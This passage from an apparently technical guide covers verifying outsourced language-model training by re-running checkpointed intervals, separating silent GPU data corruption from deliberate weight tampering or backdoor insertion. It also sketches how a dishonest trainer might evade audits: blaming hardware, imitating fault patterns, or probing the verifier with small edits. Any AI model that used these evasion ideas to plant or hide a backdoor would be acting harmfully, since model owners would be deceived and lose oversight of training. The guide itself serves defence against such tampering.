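**Repeat the interval on other hardware.** The owner should have at least two other machines re-run the interval from the same committed checkpoint:

- If they match the trainer's result, the first verifier's machine or software was probably at fault.
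- If they agree with one another but not with the trainer, the trainer's result is wrong, though it may be an accident.
- If they disagree with one another by more than the test allows, the set-up isn't repeatable enough to judge the trainer.

A second check helps only against errors that vary between attempts. A tolerance that is too strict for the dataset will reject the same honest interval again, so the owner should also test the tolerance on other honest training of the same kind.

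**Checking for a hardware fault.** Silent data corruption is a hardware error that raises no alarm. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitoring system at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, that found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs over 35 million GPU-hours. Only three caused a visible training failure.

Those figures, which come to one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours, help an owner judge a trainer's claim that the hardware was to blame. A fine-tuning run on eight GPUs for 100 hours would have about a 0.04% chance of an incident, far below even a 1% prior for tampering. A run on 10,000 GPUs for two months would have about seven on average. The rate may be higher elsewhere, because ByteDance tested its GPUs before using them and the system can't have found every fault.

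Asking the trainer to reproduce the error won't settle whether faulty hardware caused it. All the faults that Lei and colleagues found came back on the same GPU, but not every time. On one faulty GPU, they repeated the same small training job 50 times, and only one run went wrong. In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 23 defective GPUs at ByteDance. Some gave a wrong result in every repetition, while others did so as rarely as once in 100 million repetitions. Standard hardware tests missed more than 60% of the defective devices.

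The SDCHunter system instead repeats the exact job that failed, with the same data and checkpoint, and compares the results with those from healthy machines. It first compares fingerprints between groups of GPUs, then traces the earliest difference to one device. ByteDance has used it to deal with 40 incidents. It depends on deterministic training, which changed the time per step by less than 0.01% in ByteDance's measurements.

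Meta uses a similar comparison within a single machine. According to *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026), a check repeats a suspicious step, then compares the results from every pair of GPUs in the machine. The GPU whose results differ from all the others' is the faulty one, and the system takes the whole machine out of service.

These methods assume that the operator wants to find the fault. A dishonest trainer can name any GPU, and the owner can't tell whether that GPU produced the result. The pattern of the errors gives some indication of whether a fault or tampering caused them. Lei and colleagues traced one case in which the wrong values were at regular intervals in a matrix, mostly in groups of four, and another in which a single stored bit had changed. Edits to thousands of selected weights would look different, but a trainer who knew these patterns might be able to imitate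 them. Software can also cause mismatches. One alarm at ByteDance came from a bug that made the training program write outside its assigned memory.

The owner may never learn the cause, but it should reject the interval either way, because even accidental errors can do lasting damage. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) repeatedly inserted errors into the training of two small language models. Some caused a large jump in the loss that later training mostly removed. Errors in the values that determine which words the model attends to barely changed the loss at first, but left the largest difference at the end. A normal loss curve after a mismatch therefore doesn't justify keeping the result.

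If the re-runs confirm the mismatch, the owner should re-run every interval it still wants to rely on. It chose to sample 45 intervals when it thought tampering unlikely, but it now has good reason to suspect the other 55, and another random sample could miss a second altered interval.

If an audit fails, the run should return to the last verified checkpoint. A checkpoint is verified only if the verifier has re-run every interval before it. After a random audit of 45 out of 100 intervals, the verified part at the start of the run is on average less than one interval long, because the sample usually skips one of the first few intervals.

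Suppose the mismatch is in interval 60. The sample will have covered about 26 of the 59 intervals before it, so the verifier has to re-run the other 33 or so. If they all match, another trainer can start from the checkpoint at the end of interval 59 and repeat the remaining 41. The total is about 74 intervals of work, compared with 100 for a new run. Going back to a checkpoint saves little re-training if the mismatch is early, and most of the work is checking the skipped intervals if it is late.

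An operator dealing with its own faulty hardware often just removes the faulty GPU and restarts from the previous checkpoint, as ByteDance's monitoring system lets engineers do. But even honest operators sometimes have to restart from an even earlier checkpoint. Zheng and colleagues estimate that a rare fault can affect ten or more saved checkpoints before anyone notices.

If the verifier can't re-run the earlier intervals, or finds a second unexplained mismatch, discarding the model and starting again with another trainer is safer than trying to repair it, because further training doesn't reliably remove a backdoor and scans can miss one. The owner should also re-check other models from the same trainer, since they may contain alterations that earlier samples missed.

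### Checking during the run or afterwards

A verifier can re-run intervals while training continues or wait until the trainer has finished. Checking during the run lets the owner stop early. In Jia and colleagues' method, the owner can do this by withholding the next interval. Seddik and colleagues propose alternating one training step with one verification step, so the verifier can catch a poisoned step before the trainer builds on it. Even with their faster partial re-run, checking every step would add at least a third to the computation.

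Stopping early saves little on average when tampering is unlikely. For example, if there is a 1% prior probability that the trainer alters one randomly chosen interval, and the auditor checks 45% of the intervals, early detection saves about half the run in 0.45% of cases. The average saving is about 0.2% of the cost of training. If the trainer tampers only in the last interval, stopping early saves nothing.

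Hardware faults are a better reason to check early in large runs, because they are much more common there. In one job on about 32,000 GPUs, numerical problems or silent corruption caused 37 unexpected interruptions, or 5.5% of the total, according to *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026). ByteDance's monitoring added only 0.86% to training time, partly because it rechecked suspicious operations while GPUs were idle. But the trainer runs that kind of monitoring and could switch it off, so it can't replace an independent re-run.

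Early results can also help a dishonest trainer. It could make a small change, see whether the verifier rejects it, blame the hardware if so, and try a smaller change later. An owner who waits until the end gives the trainer no such feedback. The owner can also reduce the problem by revealing nothing about intervals that pass and treating any confirmed mismatch as a reason to re-run the whole record.

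Checking during the run also saves storage and barely reduces detection. If the owner waits until the trainer has committed to each interval's end state, then checks that interval with 45% probability, the chance that five altered intervals all go unchecked is 0.55^5, or 5.0%, compared with 4.6% for a single draw of exactly 45. The owner needs some spare capacity because the number of re-runs will usually fall between 35 and 55. Training can continue while a verifier checks the selected intervals, provided the owner doesn't use the model until the last check is complete.
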